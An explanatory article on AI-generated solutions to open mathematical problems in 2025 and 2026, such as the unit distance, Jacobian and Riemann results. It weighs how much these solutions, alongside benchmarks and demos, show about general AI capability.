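# Solved Mathematical Problems as Public Evidence of General AI Progress

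## What a demonstration is and how to weigh it as evidence

During 2026, AI companies published solutions to well-known unsolved problems in mathematics and presented them as evidence of how capable their newest models had become. Outsiders could not use many of these models, but they could read and check the mathematics, and they had little other evidence. Mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about how much anyone can infer from such a result about an AI system's abilities beyond mathematics.

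A public demonstration is a result that a developer publishes to show what its AI can do, in a form outsiders can check without trusting the developer. It is useful when the developer has a model that outsiders can't run and wants investors, governments or other researchers to believe that the model is a step towards general capability, meaning ability across many unlike tasks. A description of the model is weak evidence because it is easy to write whether or not it is true, and the developer may have good reasons to delay releasing the model itself. The developer can instead publish something the model produced that would have been very hard to get any other way.

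The main example is from 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The company called the model internal, meaning that it used the model itself but had not released it, and general-purpose, meaning that it had trained the model for many kinds of task and not just mathematics. According to OpenAI, the proof came from a test on a collection of Erdős's problems, and nobody had aimed the model at this one in particular. The label "general-purpose" describes how a model was trained, and a model trained this way can still be much better at some tasks than at others, so the label alone does not establish general capability.

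An open problem is a precisely stated question whose answer nobody yet knows. For example, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Drawing arrangements of points cannot settle this question because it covers every value of *n*. Settling it requires a proof, a series of steps that each follow logically from earlier steps or established facts, ending at the statement in question or its negation.

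### Why developers choose open problems

Solving an open problem is appealing as evidence partly because there was no full solution for the model to memorise. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, and one that answers a hard exam question may have been trained on the solution. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* noted, those are puzzles with known answers. A model's solution to an open problem may still not be entirely original. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that such solutions often combine existing ideas, and that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small adjustment of known methods that everyone had missed.

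Past human failures to solve a problem also help outsiders gauge its difficulty, since few of them could judge the difficulty of the argument. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon said that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. But problems described as "open" vary enormously in how much people have tried to solve them. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Claude Opus 4.8, with a budget of $50 per conjecture, resolved 30% of them. Most of the 492 had probably received little attention; for 47%, the underlying sequence's entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences listed no links or references.

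Even a long history of failed attempts is somewhat weaker evidence that a problem is hard if most of the effort went in the wrong direction. The unit distance conjecture resisted eighty years of attempts, but most people who worked on it had believed it and tried to prove it, as the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out in an email that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus printed in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. The model looked for evidence that the conjecture was false.

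The last attraction is that checking a solution is far easier than finding one. Some open problems require only a single object, such as a graph or a polynomial, which a computer can test quickly. But most require a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, and a long proof can take expert readers a long time to check. A computer can check every step of a proof if it is written in Lean, a programming language. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, came with a Lean version of each argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes an extreme case from November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians announced a day later that several checking programs had accepted it, a check no human reader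 could have done. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that the correctness of a proof in this form no longer depends on anyone's reputation or care. This is useful when the proof comes from a company with something to sell.

### Benchmark scores and product demos

Developers also report benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Every model is tested on the same questions, and the score, unlike a demonstration, includes failures as well as successes. However, the questions and their answers end up in training data.

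*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually clear case of test questions leaking into a model's training. The researchers took four publicly available base models (models that have completed only the first, general stage of training), gave each a test question after a few solved examples, and let it keep writing once it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out later questions and answers from the same tests, although none of them appeared in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, including a spelling mistake in one exercise. When the researchers withdrew credit for every leaked question, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four. Two of the other models lost less than two points, so leakage does not explain high scores in general.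 But outsiders can seldom rule it out. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable for every form of contamination.

Even when no answers have leaked, a good benchmark score may not show the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model can do well on it and still struggle with larger ones. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that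 researchers often treat a good score on a mathematics benchmark as if it were a general ability to reason mathematically. Using an open problem removes the worry about leaked answers, but it doesn't solve this problem. If anything, the inference is harder to justify, because it uses a single proof as evidence of ability of every kind.

A product demo, such as a video of an AI assistant booking a trip, can show a task that ordinary people care about. But the company chooses both the task and the recording, and viewers cannot rerun the demo. The company also chooses the problem in a mathematical demonstration, but outsiders can inspect the entire finished proof, and no editing can make a false proof true. What came before the proof stays hidden, much as it does with the video. Tao lists the number of attempts, the extent of human help and the computing power among the things that often go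 undisclosed. Newport, in the email to Marcus, argues that a company with a brilliantly general model would have something better to show, namely work that directly earns or saves its customers money. That is a reasonable point about incentives, although outsiders would find claims about such earnings or savings much harder to check than a proof.

Some researchers have tried to combine the advantages of both by building benchmarks out of open problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 open problems and *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68, and each uses the same problems for every model.

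### General capability and the rival explanation

General capability has no settled definition more exact than "ability across many unlike tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the more concrete attempts. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its proficiency in them. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing, and the storage of long-term memories. GPT-5, a model from 2025, got full marks in mathematics, zero for storing long-term memories, and 57% overall.

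Those scores are out of date, but they still show a limit of the scale. Its mathematics section stops at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks there, so a later model that proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics would gain no points for it. Critics could fairly object that a scale that gives no credit for a landmark proof is incomplete, but it is right to treat generality as breadth, which depth in one area cannot replace.

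An AI system that solves a mathematical problem may be skilled at only one kind of task. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that a mathematician compared a result of September 2026 to that match. The comparison is high praise, but a sceptic would also choose Deep Blue as an example of narrow skill.

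A general-purpose language model can draft letters and write software as well as solve mathematical problems, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. The disagreement is about how general the model's progress is, and whether whatever enabled it to solve the problem also made it better at very different tasks or only at mathematics and similar tasks such as coding. Intermediate answers are possible. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale with five levels of generality, on which mastery of a family of related tasks, such as board games, ranks well below competence in most areas of human thought. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds that a very large collection of narrow skills could be mistaken for general ability.

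Mathematics may not be one skill either. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) called OpenAI's ten August results extraordinarily impressive. He still doubted that language models beat all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would be producing a flood of results. OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, which weakens his argument, but it is still worth asking which sorts of mathematics the models are good at.

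### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory offers a way to say how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. The tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

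The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%.

Suppose a new internal model is better than its predecessors either across many unlike tasks (general progress) or only at mathematics and closely related work (narrow progress). A reader starts at even odds between the two, and thinks the model would solve a famous problem with probability 0.6 under general progress and 0.2 under narrow progress. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the model solves the problem, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 1 and the reader's belief in general progress goes from 50% to 75%.

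Now suppose the reader learns that training aimed at mathematics alone would often produce such a proof, so that the probability of the proof under narrow progress is 0.5. The ratio drops to 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, and belief reaches only about 55%. The proof is as correct and as hard to find as before, but it is more likely under narrow progress than the reader had assumed.

The result also depends on the reader's starting point. A reader who gives general progress a 20% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) ends at about 43% with the ratio of 3 and at 23% with the ratio of 1.2. People with different starting points can still agree on the ratio, and scientists often design experiments so that the probabilities behind it are known in advance. Those probabilities aren't known for demonstrations, so people can only argue for rough limits on the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive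 Logic* says this may be possible even where the separate probabilities are vague.

The weight of a proof as evidence also depends on the hypothesis being tested. A hard, correct proof gives a very large likelihood ratio for the narrow claim that a model can do research-level mathematics, because a model without that ability would almost never produce one unaided. Two people can disagree about the weight of the same proof without either being mistaken if one is evaluating that claim and the other is evaluating general capability.

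Likelihood ratios from separate results can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that the first leaves the probability of the second unchanged. Two such results, each with a ratio of 3, would bring even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Results from one model rarely meet that condition. Once a model is good enough at mathematics to solve one famous problem, we should expect a second solution whether its progress was general or narrow, so the second should change the odds very little. Success at a task far from mathematics, where we would expect a model with only narrow progress to fail, could be stronger evidence of general progress than a dozen further proofs.

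Most of the published argument falls into three views, which reflect different opinions about those probabilities. The first is that the results show broad progress. OpenAI argues that biology, engineering and medicine also require keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant fields, so a narrow advance would be unlikely to produce such proofs. The second is that the results show skill only where answers can be checked. Williams raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding, and even a member of an OpenAI team told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for AGI will be loosely specified and hard to mark as right or wrong. The third is that nobody can weigh the successes without the failures. Marcus complained in May of having "a numerator but not a denominator", since OpenAI had not said how many prompts led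 nowhere. Their supporters disagree about whether skill at proof carries over to work that no computer can mark, how many problems the developers tried and how much help the models had, and whether a success means anything before those figures are public.

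## The problems AI solved in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the most prominent AI result in mathematics was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seventeen months later, AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled several other questions that had resisted mathematicians for decades. The main results came in this order:

| Date | Developer | Problem | System | Publication |
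|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI; Google DeepMind | Five of six International Mathematical Olympiad problems | OpenAI: experimental general-purpose model without tools | OpenAI: written proofs |
| 20 May 2026 | OpenAI | Unit distance conjecture (false) | Internal general-purpose model | Proof, abridged written reasoning, companion paper by outside mathematicians |
| 20 July | Anthropic | Jacobian conjecture (false) | Claude Fable, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | Formula for a counterexample |
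| 1 August | OpenAI | Ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Internal version of Astra | Manuscripts, accounts of the reasoning, Lean proofs |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes (a smooth flow can break down) | About 10,000 agents running an internal model | Written proof, Lean proof |
| 5 October | Anthropic | 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses (both false) | Internal model | Paper by two computer scientists |
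| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture | Internal model, mostly one agent per result | 722 papers, Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI model | Computer-checked proof |
| 20 November | Anthropic | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic models, with Alpöge | 17.4 million lines of Lean |
| 4 December | OpenAI | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (false) | Internal model | Six papers, Lean proof of the central theorem |

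### From contest problems to open problems

Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested its model on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, each of which a strong teenager can solve in about ninety minutes. The model worked under the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or mathematical software. Three former medallists marked its proofs. It earned 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold, as did Google DeepMind's system. Of the 630 human contestants, 26 scored higher. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Alex Wei, who worked on the model, saw this as progress because chatbots at the time often gave a wrong answer when they couldn't find the right one.

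Contest problems are known to have short solutions, whereas a mathematician doing research can spend years trying to prove something false. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company moved partway towards research in February 2026 by running an internal model on ten research-level problems that leading specialists had posed as a challenge. The specialists already had the answers, but at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before they solved them.

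Most of the open problems that AI solved came from one website. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started collecting Erdős's problems online in 2023, and by late 2025 his list had about a thousand entries, which varied widely in difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* follows two of the site's users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who fed the problems to chatbots in batches. On Christmas morning they posted what they believed was the first autonomous AI solution, but within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved that problem himself in 1977. In early January they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier solution. In May a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. None of these problems was famous. Bloom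 was struck that most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots, and few from the companies' stronger internal models.

In April, Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial. The list included the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved a month later.

### The unit distance problem

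The aim in the unit distance problem is to place *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are at distance one. Points on a line at unit spacing give *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some of its diagonals have length one. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* illustrates this with a spacing of 1/5. Each point is then one unit from the points five steps away along either axis and, because 3² + 4² = 5², from the points three steps away along one axis and four along the other. This gives each point 12 neighbours at distance one. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². With a spacing of 1/√*m*, a point has one neighbour for every way of writing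 *m* as *a*² + *b*² with integers *a* and *b*, counting different signs and orders separately.

The best choices of *m* are products of many different primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 65 = 5 × 13. Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours. It also makes *m* larger, and if √*m* exceeds the width of the grid, the neighbours lie outside it. A grid of *n* points is √*n* steps wide, so *m* can be at most about *n*, and a number of that size has room for only about log *n* / log log *n* different primes. Doubling that many times gives each point roughly *n*^(*C*/log log *n*) neighbours, where *C* is a constant. The whole grid therefore has about

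*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

unit distances. Since log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of the best possible arrangement, so that no fixed exponent above 1 can hold for arbitrarily large *n*. The best upper bound anyone had proved, in 1984, was a constant times *n*^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

OpenAI's model showed instead that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of *n* points, for arbitrarily large *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) unit distances.

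The proof begins by treating a grid point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *b*i, where i is the square root of −1. When *a* and *b* are whole numbers, these are the Gaussian integers, and they factorise much as ordinary whole numbers do. Some ordinary primes split into two mirror-image factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors have the same length, so dividing one by the other gives a number of length one, in this case (3 + 4i)/5. This is Erdős's diagonal again, three steps across and four up, and the primes in his recipe are the ones that split.

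The Gaussian integers belong to the simplest of a family of number systems called algebraic number fields. Mathematicians build bigger fields by adding roots, such as √5 and √13. Each number in a bigger field has several values, because √5 has the same algebraic properties as −√5, so 1 + √5 could just as well be 1 − √5. In the fields the model used, each number has *f* complex values, where *f* grows with the size of the field. Using these values as coordinates turns the number system into a grid in *f*-dimensional complex space.

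Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the argument:

1. Take all the points of the high-dimensional grid that lie in a box of fixed width.
2. Keep only the first coordinate of each point. This flattens the grid into a set of points in the plane, and no two of them coincide.
3. Find many numbers in the field that have length one in every coordinate. Adding such a number to a grid point moves it by one unit in each coordinate, so it usually stays in the box, and the two flattened points are exactly one unit apart.
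4. Let *f* grow while the box stays the same width.

The last step fixes the exponent. For constants *A* and *B*, the number of points is at most *A*^*f* and the number of unit distances is at least *B*^*f* as *f* grows, ignoring a factor of two. If *B* is larger than *A*, the number of unit distances is at least the number of points raised to the power log *B* / log *A*, a fixed number above 1. For instance, if *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02 for every *f*.

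Making *B* large enough takes a great many numbers of length one. A prime that splits completely in the field supplies *f* pairs of mirror-image factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^*f* combinations, and dividing combinations by their mirror images gives numbers of length one. Some of these are lost because factorisation in big fields is usually not unique, but using more primes or higher powers makes up for the loss. The grid can also thin out too much as the field grows. To prevent this, the model used a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. The theorem provides infinite towers of ever larger fields in which the thinning stays bounded, and the construction leaves enough freedom to make the chosen primes split in every field of a tower.

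The model gave no value for δ. The companion paper's version, which needs only one splitting prime, 101, gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached δ = 0.014. The true exponent could still be anywhere from 1.014 to 4/3. The new arrangements also beat Erdős's grid only with enormous numbers of points. Understanding AI drew one with 1,345 points and counted 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

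### How original the proof was

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them wrote the companion paper, which includes a separate comment from each. They agreed that the result was important. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of what was coming.

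They disagreed more about how much invention the proof had taken. Arul Shankar gave the model the most credit and thought the proof showed that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. He noted that in its written reasoning, the model ran quickly through a wide range of ideas, then methodically worked out the crucial one once it appeared. However, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's output. As evidence of how the model reached its idea, the reasoning is therefore weaker than the proof.

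Bloom was very surprised at first, slightly less so when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own grid. He thought humans had missed it because several unlikely things had to happen together. Someone had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know enough about towers of fields to finish. The model worked very persistently and drew on a very wide range of techniques.

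Will Sawin explained why persisting with number fields had looked hopeless. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one bigger field and let the box grow. Sawin showed that this gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. The model kept the box fixed and let the field grow. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had also considered letting the fields grow, but he found the prospect intimidating and such attempts often fail. He suggested that AI systems may have an advantage because they can work on unpromising approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

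Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, with surprising hints counting for more. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Later ones would be to generalise the known grid, and then to try fields of increasing size while keeping the primes small. He guessed that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem on the number of distinct distances. Gowers said he was speculating wildly and lacked the background in number theory for a detailed assessment, but his guess has some independent support. Understanding AI reports that a postdoctoral researcher, Xiao Ma, soon got GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, to disprove the conjecture after giving it a small hint.

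Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. But without the model's proof, nothing would have prompted them to look. She also objected that the model's paper did not cite closely related work.

These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Nobody in the companion paper said that the model had invented a new mathematical tool, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that it had not come up with anything fundamentally new. The new step was to apply these tools to this problem and persist until they worked. Most mathematicians would call that original if a colleague did it, though less original than Guth and Katz's work. Within weeks, four mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture,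 about sums and products of real numbers.

To test whether the proof was luck, OpenAI gave its models the same problem again with varying amounts of computing power. According to Understanding AI's reading of the company's chart, the internal model solved it about half the time when given the most computing power. That rate is better evidence that the model can solve this problem than the original proof, which could have been one lucky success among thousands of attempts. It is weak evidence of how the model would do on other problems, though, because OpenAI chose this problem for the test after the model had solved it.

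### Counterexamples, constructions and general proofs

When Gowers first heard about the result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until something worked, even if that isn't what happened here. A proof would have had to show that no arrangement of points was a counterexample, and he expected that to require a major new idea.

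The Jacobian conjecture is the clearest case of what he had in mind. It concerns maps that turn a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) into another point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the counterexample that Alpöge posted on social media in July, with credit to Claude Fable and to Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem. The three output coordinates are:

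- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). An inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to both points, so none exists. A reader can confirm this with school algebra, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms it by computer.

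Other counterexamples are far harder to verify, and they differ less from general proofs than one might infer from Gowers's relief. The unit distance result needed an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that they all work. The exotic spheres of December are a more extreme case. According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere under continuous stretching and bending also matches it smoothly, without creases. One space that matches continuously but not smoothly is enough to disprove the conjecture, but showing that no smooth match exists means ruling out every possible one. Mathematicians do this by finding a quantity that any smooth match would preserve and showing that it differs between the two spaces.

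OpenAI's model did this in two ways. One uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, and the other counts solutions to equations from gauge theory, a part of mathematical physics. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, a Chinese news report, puts the six papers at about 465 pages. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean checker accepted the central theorem, that at least one exotic sphere exists. The Lean proof follows the second route and doesn't cover the papers' further conclusions, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. The first route relies heavily on human work. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised in it a research programme built on "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich.

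The Navier–Stokes result is also a counterexample. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth external force, forms a vortex that narrows and speeds up, with its velocity growing without bound in a finite time. Proving any one of four statements, labelled A to D, settles the official problem. A and B are that flows stay smooth, while C and D are that they can break down with an external force present. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents, and a group working on breakdown proved both C and D.

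That effort was much larger than the one in May. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work as a whole used roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A team of nearly 100 agents had first found a breakdown in the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI had started after hearing a rumour of rival work, and a dispute over credit followed.

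In August, OpenAI released ten results from its model Astra. One proved by construction that non-sofic groups exist, which had been an open question. These groups are algebraic systems that finite permutations cannot approximate. All ten results together used about $2,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's public prices. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) notes that their Lean proofs have no gaps. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledging that the model had also failed on other major problems.

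An algorithm is also a construction. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the standard method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the standard method takes about *n*³. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which disproves both assumptions. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The practical gain is negligible, since *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*² for a million numbers.

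General proofs, the kind that would have alarmed Gowers, became common in the autumn. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* stated on 21 September that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced the 6 October release, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

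The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that even distinguishing puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from those in which almost none can is NP-hard. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A known method for splitting a network into two parts always puts at least about 88% of the maximum possible number of links between them, and the proof implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. In his October post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction, a stronger claim than anyone made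 about the unit distance proof.

In May Gowers had bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not dismiss as easier than expected. The October results support him, although some of them still look like skilled recombination. One paper showed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the primes are spread, all have real part at most 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Leech and colleagues point out that the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width, and one number theorist wrote that no one had imagined proving this without proving the full hypothesis.

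OpenAI's proof of 26 October shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the other half, about the lowest possible energy of the theory's particles, was still open in late November. A solution to VP versus VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, followed on 23 November. The problem is whether a computer can evaluate polynomials such as the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table, with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. One of OpenAI's August results was a new lower bound for the permanent, which is much weaker than a solution to VP versus VNP.

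Anthropic's models proved the full Riemann hypothesis after a few months of visible progress. In early September, Axios' *AI is changing math* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a bound related to the hypothesis by coordinating about 60 subagents for a day and a half. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *n* differs from the expected number by little more than √*n*. For *n* = 10¹⁶, that limit is around a hundred million, compared with around a hundred trillion under the October result.

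The originality of this proof is harder to judge than that of the unit distance argument, which fits into a few pages. Nine experts could analyze that argument and compare it with earlier work before OpenAI announced it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will probably need years to extract the ideas from this proof's 17.4 million lines of Lean.

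## The view that solved problems show general progress

People who see these results as signs of general progress give three separate arguments, and a flaw in one would not affect the other two. OpenAI points to the kind of model that found the proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, points to the particular problem that was solved. Scott Aaronson points to what sceptics said twenty years ago would change their minds.

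### OpenAI's argument from general-purpose models

When OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May, it argued roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model found the proof. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a program around it to search through proof strategies.
2. To find the proof, the model had to keep a long argument coherent, connect distant areas of knowledge and produce work that survived expert scrutiny.
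3. Those abilities are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine, and in AI research itself.
4. So a model that can do this in mathematics should also be a stronger research partner in those fields.

Outsiders couldn't check the first premise in May because they couldn't use the model. OpenAI had made a similar claim about its Olympiad model a year earlier, and The Decoder reported then that experts wanted more detail about the method and questioned how far the results would carry over to other fields. The wording is also imprecise, because a company can train a model on a great deal of mathematics and still truthfully say that it did not train the model specifically for mathematics.

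The premise is easier to accept now. The ten August results came from an internal version of Astra, and Axios reported the release of GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, so outsiders could try a close relative of that model on any task. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices, a combination that computer scientists had sought for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that AI, specifically 6.2 Astra, generated the main ideas entirely. The public can use that same model, and people use it for much besides algorithms, so this example doesn't depend on an internal version being similar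 to a public one.

The second premise is mostly sound. One false step can ruin a proof, so a long correct proof is good evidence that a model can keep a long argument coherent. The unit distance proof also connected two distant fields, algebraic number theory and plane geometry. But both are branches of mathematics with the same standard of proof, and they are much closer to each other than either is to a clinical trial.

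Daniel Litt unintentionally gave a better version of the argument in July 2025, when he thought it obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not yet on the horizon. He guessed that the obstacles to AI doing good mathematical research by itself included long contexts, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and he thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs (quoted in Willison, 2025). If he was right, success at research mathematics means that developers have overcome some, but not necessarily all, of the obstacles that also held their models back elsewhere. A long proof takes planning and consistency, but rewards in mathematics can be clear because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A developer could therefore make a lot of progress in mathematics without learning how to train a model for work that nobody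 knows how to grade.

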